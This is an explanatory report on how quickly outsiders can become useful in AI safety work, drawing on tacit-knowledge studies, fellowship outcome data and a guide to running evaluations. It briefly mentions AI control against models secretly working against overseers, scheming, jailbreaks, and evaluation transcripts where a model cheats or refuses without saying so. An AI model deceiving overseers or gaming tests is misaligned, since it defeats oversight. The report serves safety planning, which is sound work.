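# Which AI safety tasks newly arrived outsiders can do on short notice

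## What makes a safety task easy or hard for a newcomer?

AI safety is the work of finding out how artificial intelligence systems could cause serious harm and preventing that harm. Part of it is alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the aims its developers and users intend. The rest deals with misuse, security, and the rules under which companies build and release their models. Suppose the work becomes urgent because a new model has an ability nobody planned for, or because an accident frightens a government. Within days, engineers, biologists, lawyers and civil servants offer to help, and someone who runs a safety team has to decide what forty capable newcomers will do next week.

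A newcomer here is a capable person from another field with no prior work in AI safety. Short notice means a few days to about three months between the call for help and the first useful work. The main thing to track is ramp-up time, which is the time from a person's arrival until their work is worth more than the help they need. The same person may be useful within days under a supervisor (an experienced colleague who sets and checks the work) but need years before they can do it alone.

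Some alignment researchers expect a rush of this kind. They think most of the decisive work will happen in the last few years, or even months, before AI becomes powerful enough to transform society, because only then will they have systems that resemble the ones they need to make safe, and be able to try a method and quickly see what it does. In *What's the short timeline plan?* Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, treats it as plausible that an AI could replace a top researcher at a leading AI company by 2027. He asks what plan would suit a company that believed this and would accept at most three months' delay. He assumes no scientific breakthrough in the meantime, so his answer relies on doing much more of what is already done: tests of models, security, monitoring of what models write and do, and control, meaning safeguards that hold even if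 a model is secretly working against its overseers. For control, he asks for something like a hundred times the work that Redwood Research has done. Outsiders or AI systems would probably have to supply part of that labour.

### The work and the people who might do it

Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do. An established evaluation already has tasks, software and a scoring rule, but someone still has to handle elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and tuning needed to bring out what the model can do so that the test does not understate it. In red-teaming, people are authorised to try to make a system misbehave so that its developers can find and fix the weakness. Annotation means human ratings, labels, corrections or written answers that developers use to train or test a model.

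Engineering covers the software and infrastructure that support all of this, including security and the monitors that scan a model's outputs for signs of trouble. Policy work turns technical findings into laws, standards and company rules. Researchers look for methods and explanations that nobody has yet. Interpretability researchers, for example, study what happens inside a model and why it produces its outputs.

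The people who write in will be just as mixed. Software and security engineers can build and break systems but may never have looked closely at a language model. Scientists from other fields know how to design an experiment and question its results. Domain experts, such as virologists or power grid specialists, can tell whether an answer in their own subject is right, and policy professionals know how a draft becomes a rule that people obey. These groups are based on background, whereas MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, groups people by how they work. A supervisor can't tell from a person's expertise which safety task they could do within the week.

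### What written instructions leave out

Writing everything down may not be enough to prepare for newcomers. Philosophers and sociologists of science have collected reasons for this over some sixty years. They use the term "tacit knowledge" for know-how that people gain through practice and contact with those who have it, and that written instructions do not fully convey.

The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) observed that he could ride a bicycle and swim but could not say how he kept his balance or stayed afloat. He explained that a skilled person relies on many particulars, which he called "subsidiarily" known, while attending to the whole they form. He argued that anyone who turns their full attention on one of these particulars destroys the meaning it had as part of the whole. An evaluator may be in this position when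 she skims a long transcript and correctly remarks that the search tool broke and the model did not really fail, but would struggle to list what she saw.

The sociologist Harry Collins studied the same idea in laboratories. Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure when nobody else had got one to work much above half that pressure. It cost between £500 and £2,000, and a person who had built the simpler version once could build another in a few days. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed staff at length in seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and later visited the North American laboratories they had learned from. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, although several had tried and the literature was by then considerable. The laboratories that succeeded had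 visited a working laser, telephoned the people who ran it, or exchanged staff with them; four of the twelve transfers that Collins mapped involved someone moving for a while. He also heard of two attempts to learn from an informant who had all the particulars but had never built a laser, both of which failed.

One of the missing details was the length of a wire. As Collins recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A*, a builder who worked from the circuit diagram would naturally put the big, heavy capacitor on the bench. The lead to the top electrode was then too long, and its high inductance stopped the laser from working. A builder who had seen a working laser made an awkward metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. Written information could also make the job seem harder than it was. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of its electrodes, which left the impression that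 the machining had to be very precise. One British group found the job impossible. Another filed the electrodes roughly to shape using templates, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success.

These cases do not all support Polanyi's strong claim. The rule about the capacitor lead fits in one sentence, once somebody has noticed that it matters. A phone call could have corrected the false impression in the electrode story. And some of the scientists withheld knowledge by answering a visitor's questions truthfully but volunteering nothing, knowing that the visitor would not think to ask about the details that counted. So the TEA laser study shows that documents failed, but not how much of the missing knowledge was impossible to write down and how much was unnoticed or withheld. The difference matters to a team in a hurry because a supervisor can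 recover unnoticed knowledge by watching the first newcomer get stuck and adding a line to the instructions. *Replication after Collins* (Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in psychology, where trying to repeat a study forces researchers to reflect on the skill and experience that it depends on.

Collins thought the TEA laser suited his argument unusually well because the field was new and few people had learned its techniques as students. AI safety is also new, which makes the comparison closer. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a later case of such a delay, involving a Russian measurement of how little energy a sapphire crystal loses as it vibrates. Western laboratories did not repeat the measurement successfully until 1999, about twenty years after the original, and Collins attributes at least part of the gap to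 missing tacit knowledge.

Nuclear weapons supply the largest and grimmest body of evidence. For a chapter of MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers had computer programs of up to a million lines and decades of test results. They still said that a new colleague with a background in the relevant physics needed "five years to become useful", and perhaps ten to train properly. One had tried to set the knowledge down in a classified textbook and could not do it. These people had an interest in describing their craft as hard to replace, since a ban on nuclear testing threatened it, and their figures are recollections. But the history points the same way. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the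 American plutonium bomb, and as Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, point out, the Soviet copy took four years, slightly longer than the original. (Some of that time went into making plutonium in a country that war had wrecked, so tacit knowledge cannot take all the blame.)

A good counter-example comes from the Livermore weapons laboratory in California, which picked three young physicists because they knew nothing about weapons, gave them only unclassified material, and asked them to design a bomb. After about three years of part-time work they had a credible design, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. They did only the paper design, the part that explicit knowledge covers best. Still, Mackenzie and Spinardi concede that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly. It seems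 that outsiders can often produce a rough version of something without insiders' help. Whether that is useful depends on the task, and in safety work a rough answer can be worse than none if people trust it.

Newcomers can still be useful in less than five years. Collins's laboratories and the Soviet programme were trying to reproduce a whole device, largely on their own. MacKenzie describes how the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, which built the first atomic bombs, used newcomers differently. The plan in autumn 1942 was for eighteen physicists, twenty assistants and five secretaries, but less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. The first recruits got five lectures on what physicists already knew. As the laboratory grew, it gave new arrivals narrowly defined tasks. When the physicists needed a huge amount of arithmetic for their model of the implosion, a group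 of women, many of them married to the scientists, did it on mechanical calculators for weeks, with one woman adding, another multiplying and another cubing. They did not need to understand implosion, because someone who did had divided the problem into pieces.

Other recruits were valuable because of what they already knew. The laboratory hired an entomologist and other biologists because they were used to handling tiny samples, which was how the available plutonium came. Implosion turned out to involve fluid dynamics, which gave the nuclear physicists trouble. Most of the simple physical intuitions reportedly came from conversations with Geoffrey Taylor, a very experienced British specialist in that subject. A newcomer's tacit knowledge from another field can be what a team lacks, provided someone on the team recognises that it is relevant.

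Learning by contact takes up the time of the people who already have the knowledge. One of the laser's inventors told Collins that requests for talks and conference appearances had halted his development programme for a full year, during which he travelled 86,000 miles. The laboratory that was the main source of help within Britain also seems to have become harder to reach as enquiries increased. An emergency would concentrate the same demand into weeks, which is one reason for the proposals to form a reserve corps and make the contacts beforehand.

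### What training can and cannot fix

A newcomer who gets stuck may lack something other than tacit knowledge, and the remedy depends on what is missing.

Model-specific knowledge is familiarity with one AI model, its code, its tools and its usual behaviour. An engineer with years of testing experience won't know, on her first day at a new company, that its model tends to stop partway through a task when a file is too long, or that the logs leave out failed tool calls. Someone can write most of this down, and a good page of notes saves days, but the knowledge goes out of date with each new model. When an emergency involves a model that appeared last week, the veterans lack this knowledge too, so newcomers are at less of a disadvantage than usual.

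Training builds tacit knowledge more slowly, and mostly through social interaction. Collins and Evans argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy* that this is the only way to gain it. Collins also argues, in a book that Taber (2013) reviewed, that a very significant part of it belongs to a community rather than to any individual. If he is right, working in a team will teach a newcomer things that neither a recorded course nor an hour a week with one expert could.

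Newcomers may also lack access, which teaching can't fix. Hobbhahn suggests analyzing 100 million real model responses to see how often models do something like scheming, that is, deceive their overseers to pursue their own aims. He calls this a low-effort project with a high return, but says it requires a large amount of real deployment data. A competent data scientist from a bank might do much of the analysis in her first month, but she can't start until the company that holds the data gives her access. Newcomers to the weapons laboratories could also have the ability before they had access. MacKenzie mentions reports of scientists who drafted roughly feasible bomb designs from public documents while they waited for their security clearance.

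A team that confuses these gaps will waste its first weeks by training people who only need access, or by giving access to people who need a month of working beside someone experienced.

### Five tests for a task

The laser and bomb cases suggest questions to ask about any task before giving it to a newcomer. The five below are this report's own synthesis, and nobody has validated them as a set. They are meant for sorting tasks, not for scoring people.

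1. Is there a written procedure?
2. Is checking the work cheaper than doing it?
3. Does feedback come in hours or in months?
4. Does the task need internal code or models?
5. What does an error cost if nobody notices it?

A written procedure should count as making a task easier for newcomers only if an outsider has already completed the task with it. Collins found an unusually thorough article on the TEA laser, with scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory that wanted to follow it still telephoned the authors first to check the tolerances, and after the call decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium. Instructions that only their authors have used likely have similar gaps. Some safety work is even less well specified. In control experiments, one team plays the untrustworthy model and another defends against it. *What's the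 short timeline plan?* lists the rules for what each side may do among the open questions, so even a highly skilled attacker who joined now would first have to help write them.

Checking matters because a newcomer saves the supervisor no work if she must redo the task to find out whether it was done right. In weapons production, an inspector could measure a machined part without damaging it, so a doubtful part was easy to catch. But the quality of certain metal bonds in a cruise missile warhead could be adequately tested only by destroying them, and when preparing the surfaces, the makers found no instrument as good as a person who knew the right shade of haze. Software that must pass a set of automatic tests resembles the machined part in how easily it can be checked, while a judgment that a model's stated reasoning reflects its real reasoning is closer to the bond.

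Quick feedback can make up for poor instructions, since people who see their mistakes the same afternoon will correct many of them without help. If results come only every three months, a newcomer working on short notice gets a single lesson. Weapons designers learned from nuclear tests, which were few and expensive, and even a successful prediction might come from a faulty model that happened to give the right number. Gusterson (2005) describes how, since the tests stopped, the laboratories have been trying to train a new generation of scientists to look after devices they cannot test. Anyone who studies how a future AI system might behave has a similar problem.

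Newcomers can start work on a public model immediately, but work on an unreleased one can't begin until contracts, accounts and background checks are complete. Opening forty new accounts on internal systems in a single week also makes it harder to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, from theft. Keeping the weights secure is one of Hobbhahn's two minimum conditions for avoiding catastrophe.

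MacKenzie's book gives an example of an unnoticed error in its chapter on accidents involving computers. Between 1982 and 1991, a hospital in North Staffordshire gave cancer patients too little radiation because somebody corrected for the distance between machine and patient when the software already did so. It is hard to judge clinically which deaths resulted from the underdosing, but the estimate is in the tens. The arithmetic was correct, but whoever added the correction didn't know the software already included it, and an underdose isn't obvious on the day it is given. Poor elicitation is the closest equivalent in safety testing, because the model's low score looks like good news and nobody has a reason to check it.

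The table applies the five tests to four tasks. The entries are judgments about a typical case, and a supervisor who knows the actual task should overrule them.

| Task | Written procedure? | Checking against doing | Feedback | Internal access? | Cost of an unnoticed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running an existing benchmark | Yes, usually with code | Much cheaper: rerun a sample, compare with known scores | Hours | Only for unreleased models | A model looks less capable, or safer, than it is |
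| Rating model answers | Yes, rating guidelines | Cheaper if a sample will do; a second opinion costs as much as the first | Hours to days, if some items have known answers | Seldom | Small for one rating, large if many raters share a mistake and the ratings go into training |
| Drafting a technical annex to a rule | Partly: format and precedents, but not the content | Cheaper, for a reader who knows both the technology and the law | Weeks to months | Seldom code, often confidential information | A bad requirement stays in force until someone amends it |
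| Choosing a new interpretability question | No | Hardly cheaper: the research itself is the check | Months | Not always; openly available models serve for many questions | Months of wasted work, mostly the project's own |

Based on this comparison, a newcomer should be useful soonest in running a benchmark, followed closely by rating answers, then drafting the annex, and finally choosing the interpretability research question. The largest gap seems to be between rating answers and drafting the annex. Adding up the columns would be the wrong way to reach this order. A poor research question does less harm than an error in the annex, since it mostly hurts the people who chose it, but choosing one still comes last because a newcomer has no procedure to follow and almost no way to discover within three months that the choice was poor. Choosing well takes research taste, the judgment about which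 questions, experiments and results are worth pursuing.

The benchmark row is weakest in the final column. Running a benchmark is easy, but a newcomer can easily use the wrong settings and report a misleadingly reassuring number. Newcomers can probably run benchmarks early if someone experienced supervises them and checks a sample of the transcripts, and work independently later. Ratings need a different precaution, because a mistake in the guidelines can spread through thousands of answers before anyone compares their ratings.

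The order also depends on what newcomers, including Taylor and the entomologist, already know. A lawyer who has drafted technical regulations for aviation already knows how to do the hard part of the annex but may find the benchmark software baffling, so for her the first and third tasks could change places. A chemist who rates answers about chemistry draws on twenty years of tacit knowledge that a general rater with the same guidelines lacks.

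All of this is a hypothesis, and most of the evidence for it comes from work on lasers and bombs. Software should be easier for newcomers in one respect, because a program can be copied exactly, while a copied electrode always differed slightly from the original. The ranking would be doubtful if capable engineers regularly produced benchmark scores that experienced teams could not reproduce, or if people fresh from other sciences picked good research questions within a few weeks of arriving. It would also be doubtful if ramp-up time depended much more on the person than on the task, in which case a supervisor would do better to interview newcomers than to sort tasks by difficulty.

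## How long do career switchers take to become useful?

The closest evidence on ramp-up time comes from training programmes for people who want to move into AI safety. The people they admit often finish a supervised research project in three to six months, and most of those who answer later surveys are still in the field. The programmes publish figures on jobs, papers and confidence but do not measure ramp-up time, so anyone planning for a crisis has to estimate it from those figures.

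### How the programmes work

The shortest courses consist mostly of reading and discussion. BlueDot Impact, a philanthropic start-up, teaches free online courses of 25 to 40 hours, either in one intensive week or part-time over several. It says groups of about eight do two or three hours of reading before each two-hour session with a facilitator. That's enough to learn the main arguments and vocabulary. For people who have decided to switch, BlueDot Impact's *Programs* advertises eight full-time weeks in San Francisco, which it claims provide years of context. The organisation also pays people while they retrain. BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* reports 84 grants so far, totalling $5.3 million, or about $63,000 each. Grants of that size suggest that it expects a switch to take months.

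ARENA teaches technical skills full-time and in person. Its eighth course ran in London for five weeks in May and June 2026. Participants spent one week each on the basics of neural networks, interpretability, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding what it does well) and evaluations, and the final week on a small project. They programmed in pairs and could ask teaching assistants for help. Of 571 applicants, 26 finished. Twelve of the 26 held or were pursuing a doctorate, and eight had already worked or done research in AI safety.

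On average, participants rated their skill in evaluations at 3.7 out of 10 before the course and 7.3 after it. They estimated that learning all the material alone would have taken 9.6 weeks on average, and the evaluations part 1.3 weeks. This is consistent with the guess that newcomers can do established evaluations first. Some also asked for clearer guidance on what separates a strong evaluation from a weak one, so they may have learned to run evaluations before learning to judge them. Self-study can also fail because people don't finish. *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* describes TARA, a part-time course built on ARENA's material, whose participants gave themselves an average 41.8% chance of finishing that material alone.

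The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) starts people on real projects. Between February and May 2026, it offered more than 130 part-time, remote projects, each with a mentor. Mentees work 5 to 20 hours a week, so the three months amount to roughly 1.5 to 6.5 full-time weeks. SPAR typically looks for mentors with about as much research experience as a late PhD student or a MATS scholar. A few months of full-time research may therefore be enough for some people to guide a beginner.

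MATS gives its scholars full-time work with an experienced researcher. In 2024 the research phase lasted ten weeks, and scholars could apply to extend it by four months. For summer 2026 MATS received about 2,200 applications and made about 120 offers. In its empirical track, research skills made up half of an applicant's score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. MATS multiplied the research score by 0.6 if the applicant's experience was distant from the projects they wanted. Someone with equal marks on all three would lose a fifth of their total this way. Many newcomers in a crisis would come from such distant fields.

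Anthropic runs a four-month fellowship on its own research questions. Fellows choose a project pitched by Anthropic's researchers and shape it with them. Applicants don't need a PhD, published papers or machine learning experience; USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists strong Python programming as the main technical requirement. Anthropic originally planned for six months and aimed for every fellow to finish with a paper as first or joint first author. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and over 65% have published something from the fellowship. One fellow worked out how to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) after seeing only a handful of attacks, and Anthropic calls this a key component of safeguards it later deployed. This is better evidence of usefulness than a job title, but it is a single case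 chosen by Anthropic.

None of these schedules suits an emergency. ARENA opened applications on 24 February 2026 and began teaching on 25 May, 90 days later, after a coding test and interviews. A crisis team that copied this procedure would use up its three months before training began.

### What happened to the participants

The most recent sizable survey is also the hardest to interpret. MATS heard from 123 alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply. Its cohort breakdown shows 83% to 100% of each group working at an AI safety organisation, but its written summary gives 50% to 80% or more. The publication figures may be more informative. In the two most recent groups, 33% and 40% had published since MATS, compared with 70% and 75% in the two before. Those groups had 10 to 20 members each, but we would expect this gap if papers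 usually come out months after the programme ends.

Thirty-two alumni said MATS had helped them by building their research or technical skill, 30 by strengthening their résumé, 24 by giving them professional connections and 21 by giving them a mentor's reference. So a good part of a programme's effect is to make employers willing to hire people, separately from any gain in their ability.

In an earlier survey, from the first half of 2024, MATS got answers from 72 alumni of its first four programmes, or 46% of the total. Of these, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control and 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78%. The true share of alumni still in the field would be about 36% if everyone who didn't answer had left and about 90% if they had all stayed, but both extremes are unlikely. If people still in the field were twice as likely to answer as people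 who had left, the true share would be 64%.

In the same survey, 68% had published alignment research, most commonly as a post on the forum LessWrong. Formal papers are rarer. MATS later counted that 446 fellows had co-authored just over 150 papers, about one for every three fellows.

The best evidence on timing comes from the 2024 extension. Almost all of its 36 scholars joined to continue their research; they generally felt that ten weeks had given them momentum but left them far from publishable results. The extension gave them up to four more months, and about 75% published their research in some form, including blog posts and code. Of the 18 scholars MATS reached about five months after the extension ended, eleven were working full-time on AI safety, four were doing some related work, and three had no paid position. Many had hoped to join a frontier lab (a company that builds the most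 advanced models), but MATS found no clear case of one who succeeded.

BlueDot followed a much less selective group for longer. It offered places on its 2022 alignment course to 342 of 450 applicants and estimated that 18 of the 342 already worked on AI safety. Two years later, its staff looked everyone up online, sent out a survey, and judged that 123, just over a third, now worked in the field more or less full-time. That is a lower share than the fellowships report, even after two years. Of the 105 who had moved into the field, 85 had already said they wanted to, and BlueDot credits the course with most of the other 20. BlueDot now claims that 25% of graduates find impactful roles within six months, but BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* says that staff scout for high-potential participants during the course and introduce them to hiring managers, so that figure isn't due to the teaching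 alone.

Some people need more than one fellowship. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay examined the profiles of 647 current and past fellows from nine programmes, some of them in policy. He found that 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Of these, 80 had done one before and 72 had done one after, including some who had done both. One commenter thought this reasonable, since a career change may take three months for some people and six for others. Some fellows may also do a second fellowship because they couldn't find a job. Clay estimates that around 80% still work in AI safety, but he calls the figure directional, had no formal definition of such work, and could only include people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn. Constellation also reports over 80% for the first cohort of its *Astra Fellowship*, a five-month programme in Berkeley.

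### Whom can a team hire from outside?

These averages mix people who do very different work. To find out what organisations needed, yams, Jones and colleagues conducted interviews for MATS in early 2024 with 31 senior researchers, leaders, funders and policy experts. Each interview lasted half an hour to two hours. The team sorted researchers into three types.

Amplifiers know enough about the research to contribute to it, but are best at managing people and projects or at communicating. Interviewees reported that organisations often successfully hire amplifiers who have had limited exposure to AI safety, because other industries already train people in these skills.

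Iterators run many experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next experiment. They are easier to find outside the field than original theorists, but may still need six months or more of training because the work requires deep specialist knowledge.

Connectors link theory to experiment and propose new directions. According to the interviews, hiring them from outside is "nearly impossible" because people learn to reason about AI safety mainly by doing it for a long time and discussing it with others who are doing the same. Even inexperienced connectors already in the field tend not to contribute much.

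The six-month figure is how long an outsider takes to reach the standard for a permanent post, but according to the same account, inexperienced Iterators can contribute strongly to a team with a large backlog of experiments. MATS kept the interviews anonymous and published a distilled consensus, so readers can't tell how many of the 31 interviewees would endorse six months. The figure may also be out of date. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and reported that AI automation was raising the bar for human contributors and that too few senior people were available to supervise juniors.

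One of the authors later wrote that many interviewees wanted something like fifty more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. That ratio may be the most practical finding for a team with forty offers of help. A crisis team should perhaps make an experienced project manager one of the first people it takes on, before most of the engineers. Good managers may be scarce, though. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team replied that management was its most important vacancy and had been hard to fill, because the team wanted someone who had worked in research or engineering and also liked managing people.

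*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, an essay written after the Hugging Face hack of July 2026, is far more optimistic. It claims that mid-career professionals already have the skills they need and could learn enough about safety from roughly a week of reading followed by a weekend workshop. Its model is Praxis, an event whose organisers picked champion debaters from competition results, sent them reading, gave them two days of talks and then helped those who were interested apply for positions.

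The essay and the MATS interviews disagree less than they seem to. The essay is mostly about communications, operations and management, which is Amplifier work, and according to both sources outsiders can do it. Its author also wants participants to leave the workshop keen to join the field, and proposes a career transition grant as the next step, so the week and the weekend are only the start of a longer change. The essay has no figures on how well participants worked afterwards. A sceptical commenter agreed that an operations hire might need only the basics at first, but thought most people need structured help to learn another way of seeing the world. Operations staff can probably start after a week or so if someone knowledgeable checks decisions that depend on the research. The essay gives no evidence that a physicist could start designing interpretability experiments that quickly.

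### Why a crisis would give different numbers

The biggest problem with using ARENA and MATS to estimate how long career switchers take is selection. Each program makes offers to about one applicant in twenty, and MATS says it's more reliable to choose people who are "90 percent of the way there" than to train even a very fast learner from scratch. The ten weeks at MATS therefore cover only the last part of a process that MATS says usually takes years, and a volunteer new to alignment would have to go through all of it.

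Employment is also a poor measure of usefulness. Six of ARENA's 26 graduates had full-time AI safety jobs lined up when the course ended, but all six had them lined up before it began. Someone with a job may still need more help than they give, and a SPAR mentee who hasn't found one may already have saved a mentor a week of work.

Career switchers might become useful faster in a crisis than the programmes suggest. Most of the programmes train people for research careers, while a crisis team would have narrower tasks and could supervise its volunteers closely. The volunteers might also be more experienced. In the 2024 MATS survey, 40% of the alumni had only a bachelor's degree, and someone with fifteen years in security engineering would bring much more. We can't tell from the available data whether these reasons outweigh the reasons to expect the opposite.

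### A hundred arrivals over twelve weeks

To see which of these uncertainties matters most, suppose 100 newcomers arrive on the same day. Thirty are organisers and managers, sixty are engineers or experimental scientists, and ten want to set new research directions. All have accounts and contracts that day, and nobody leaves.

We assume that the organisers become useful under supervision after two weeks. We also assume that twelve of the sixty engineers and scientists (a fifth) are nearly ready, as a programme's entrants would be, and can contribute to safety experiments after four weeks. The other 48 need 26 weeks, in line with the MATS interviews, and the ten would-be research leaders need more than twelve weeks. The two-week figure and the one-fifth share are guesses.

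After twelve weeks, 42 of the 100 people are useful. The 30 organisers have each done ten weeks of useful work and the 12 nearly ready people have each done eight, for a total of 396 useful person-weeks out of a possible 1,200. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Useful people at week 12 | Useful person-weeks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 396 |
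| Organisers need one week, not two | 42 | 426 |
| Organisers need six weeks | 42 | 276 |
| Only 3 of the 60 engineers and scientists are nearly ready | 33 | 324 |
| 30 of the 60 are nearly ready | 60 | 540 |
| Everyone waits three weeks for access | 42 | 270 |
| The 48 slower people get a simpler, checkable task that takes three weeks to learn | 90 | 828 |
| All 100 are useful after one week | 100 | 1,100 |

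Of the sixty engineers and scientists who turned up, twelve were nearly ready. A programme that admitted only those twelve could truthfully report that its participants became useful in four weeks, but the other 48 would take five months longer.

The argument about mid-career professionals makes little difference for organisers, the people it was mainly about. If they need one week instead of two, the team gains only 30 person-weeks. Applying the same optimism to all 100 people would almost triple the total, and a planner who did so would promise far more than the team could deliver. A three-week wait for access would lose the team 126 person-weeks, more than four times the gain from faster organisers.

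Switching to a simpler task has the largest effect of any single realistic change. It also saves experts' time. If each of the 48 slower people took four hours of help a week while learning to run experiments, together they would occupy nearly five full-time experts for all twelve weeks and produce little in return. But the three weeks assumed for learning a simpler task is the least certain number in the table. The closest evidence is ARENA participants' estimate that they would need 1.3 weeks to learn evaluations alone, and those participants had already passed a coding test and an interview.

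## Can newcomers run established evaluations?

A team looking for simple, checkable work for its less prepared recruits will probably consider established evaluations first. Capable engineers can probably run the simplest ones within a week if an experienced evaluator approves the set-up and checks the results. Tests of agents, meaning models that use tools and work through many steps on their own, are a poor first assignment because even experienced teams struggled in 2026 to score these tests and contain the agents.

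### What an evaluator does

Newcomers can now follow a guide to running existing evaluations, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), written for outside organisations that test models. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the European Union. The Network expects new evaluators to begin with automated evaluations, in which software marks the answers, so the guide covers only these. It leaves out agents, red-teaming and the interpretation of results.

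Evaluators first choose a test. They write down why they are testing and what they want to measure, then go through the public benchmarks. They drop any that the strongest models all find easy, and check whether the questions may have leaked into training data. An engineer can draw up this list, but someone who knows how a biological attack would work needs to judge whether a high score on virology exam questions is strong evidence about the danger of one.

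Then they need software, and many use Inspect, a free framework that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) released in May 2024. Its companion collection, Inspect Evals, now holds more than 200 ready-made evaluations, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*. UK AISI designed the evaluations to be easy to run. An engineer installs a Python package and starts a test from the command line.

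Question-and-answer tests need little more than that. But if the model can run code or use other tools, evaluators must also build a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the model can reach. UK AISI publishes a toolkit for this and notes that software engineers have long known how to run programs they don't trust. A security engineer from a bank may therefore be better at this step than many evaluators. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* advises isolating tests enough that they can't affect live systems in unexpected ways, though this is hard to verify.

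Evaluators should run a few questions first and check the logs before paying for a full run. They should also record the exact model version and who hosts it, because models offered under the same name by two hosts can differ in ability. Comparing early results with the developer's published scores catches many such problems.

Elicitation is harder to learn from a manual. The International Network suggests splitting the questions into three sets: two to five for trying things out, 70–80% for tuning the prompts and settings, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the final run. It calls tuning on the final questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes. A newcomer can follow the splitting rule and still stop tuning too early. If a model fails after twenty prompts, it may lack the ability or it may need another prompt, and only people who have seen many models fail have much sense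 of which is more likely.

Next, someone reads the transcripts to check whether the model misread the instructions, put a right answer in the wrong format, refused to try without saying so, or found a way to cheat. Newcomers can sort transcripts into categories like these once someone has written them down. Spotting a failure that fits none of them takes something closer to the laser builders' tacit knowledge. *Which evals resources would be good?* describes much of evaluators' expertise as latent knowledge that professionals have built up over time.

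Software scores multiple-choice tests automatically. Another language model usually marks longer answers using a marking scheme, and a person compares a sample of its marks with human ones. Someone still has to calculate the uncertainty in the scores. For this, *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) recommends comparing two models question by question.

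An economist who had never tested a language model could work out on her first day whether one model is likely to be better than another. Suppose model A answers 350 of 500 questions correctly and model B answers 325, a difference of 5 percentage points. If she treats the two scores as unrelated, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 11 points, so A may not be better. But she can also compare the models question by question. Suppose both got the same 300 questions right, A alone got another 50 and B alone another 25. Subtracting B's mark from A's on each question gives 1, 0 or −1. The standard error is the standard deviation of these differences divided by the square root of the number of questions, which is 0.384/√500, or 1.7 points. The interval shrinks to between 1.6 and 8.4 points, so A is very likely better.

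Nobody seems to have timed newcomers on each step, so the division below is an estimate.

| Step | What a competent engineer can do from documentation | What needs experience |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the test | List the candidates and drop those that are too easy | Decide whether the score bears on the danger in question |
| Set up the software | Install it, connect the model, record the settings | Very little for question-and-answer tests |
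| Isolate the model | Build a standard sandbox | Find the ways out that the checklist omits |
| Run it | Start small, then do the full run | Recognise an implausible result |
| Check elicitation | Keep tuning questions and final questions apart | Judge whether the model could do better |
| Read transcripts | Sort them into written categories | Notice a new kind of failure |
| Score | Apply the rule | Decide what to do when the rule doesn't fit |
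| Report uncertainty | Calculate the intervals | Say what the number means |

### What outsiders have already done

Volunteers helped build Inspect Evals, a collection of AI evaluations. Abbas and colleagues, who ran the collection, organised them into five-week cohorts with one project manager for every five to ten engineers. After a week of onboarding, each volunteer wrote a plan for the manager and a peer to review, wrote the code, and then submitted it with a report on the results. Their task was harder than running a finished test because they had to rebuild a benchmark from a published paper. The collection had more than 70 evaluations after eight months, though not all came from the cohorts.

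In the main check Abbas and colleagues describe, volunteers worked in pairs and tried each other's versions on part of the data, and someone ran a leading model to see whether its score came within 5% of the published one. Larger deviations were fairly common, and Abbas and colleagues blame the benchmarks' creators for not publishing their exact settings. Abbas and colleagues don't say how many volunteers took part or how much of the volunteers' code the reviewers had to rewrite.

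Some of the deviations may also have been noise. To save money, contributors often tested only 10–20% of the questions, or as many as $100 would buy. Suppose a pair runs 100 random questions from a much larger test on which the model would score 60%. Even if their code is correct, the result will be more than five points off by chance about a quarter of the time. A newcomer who doesn't know this could spend two days looking for a bug that doesn't exist.

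Errors did get through. *Arcadia Impact's Inspect Evals*, a September 2025 funding request from the organisation that then maintained the collection, summarised detailed feedback from eight staff at the British and American government institutes. Some evaluations crashed, and others failed silently, for example because a tool was badly configured or because a model had cheated and nobody had noticed. The staff distrusted the code enough to repeat the quality checks themselves, which took some of the time that the volunteers were supposed to save. Arcadia Impact also expected to have only about two-thirds of the engineering time it needed to answer contributors promptly. Because it was asking for money, it had a reason to stress this shortage, but none to exaggerate the faults in its own product.

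The collection has since become harder to contribute to. Under Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide*, outsiders can no longer submit code for new evaluations; they keep the code themselves and add a listing to a register. According to Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.22.0*, the new maintainers accept code changes only from people they have already approved, and ask everyone else to report faults and upload logs that show them. Forty volunteers arriving tomorrow could still run tests and report faults, but they would need approval before they could fix the collection's code.

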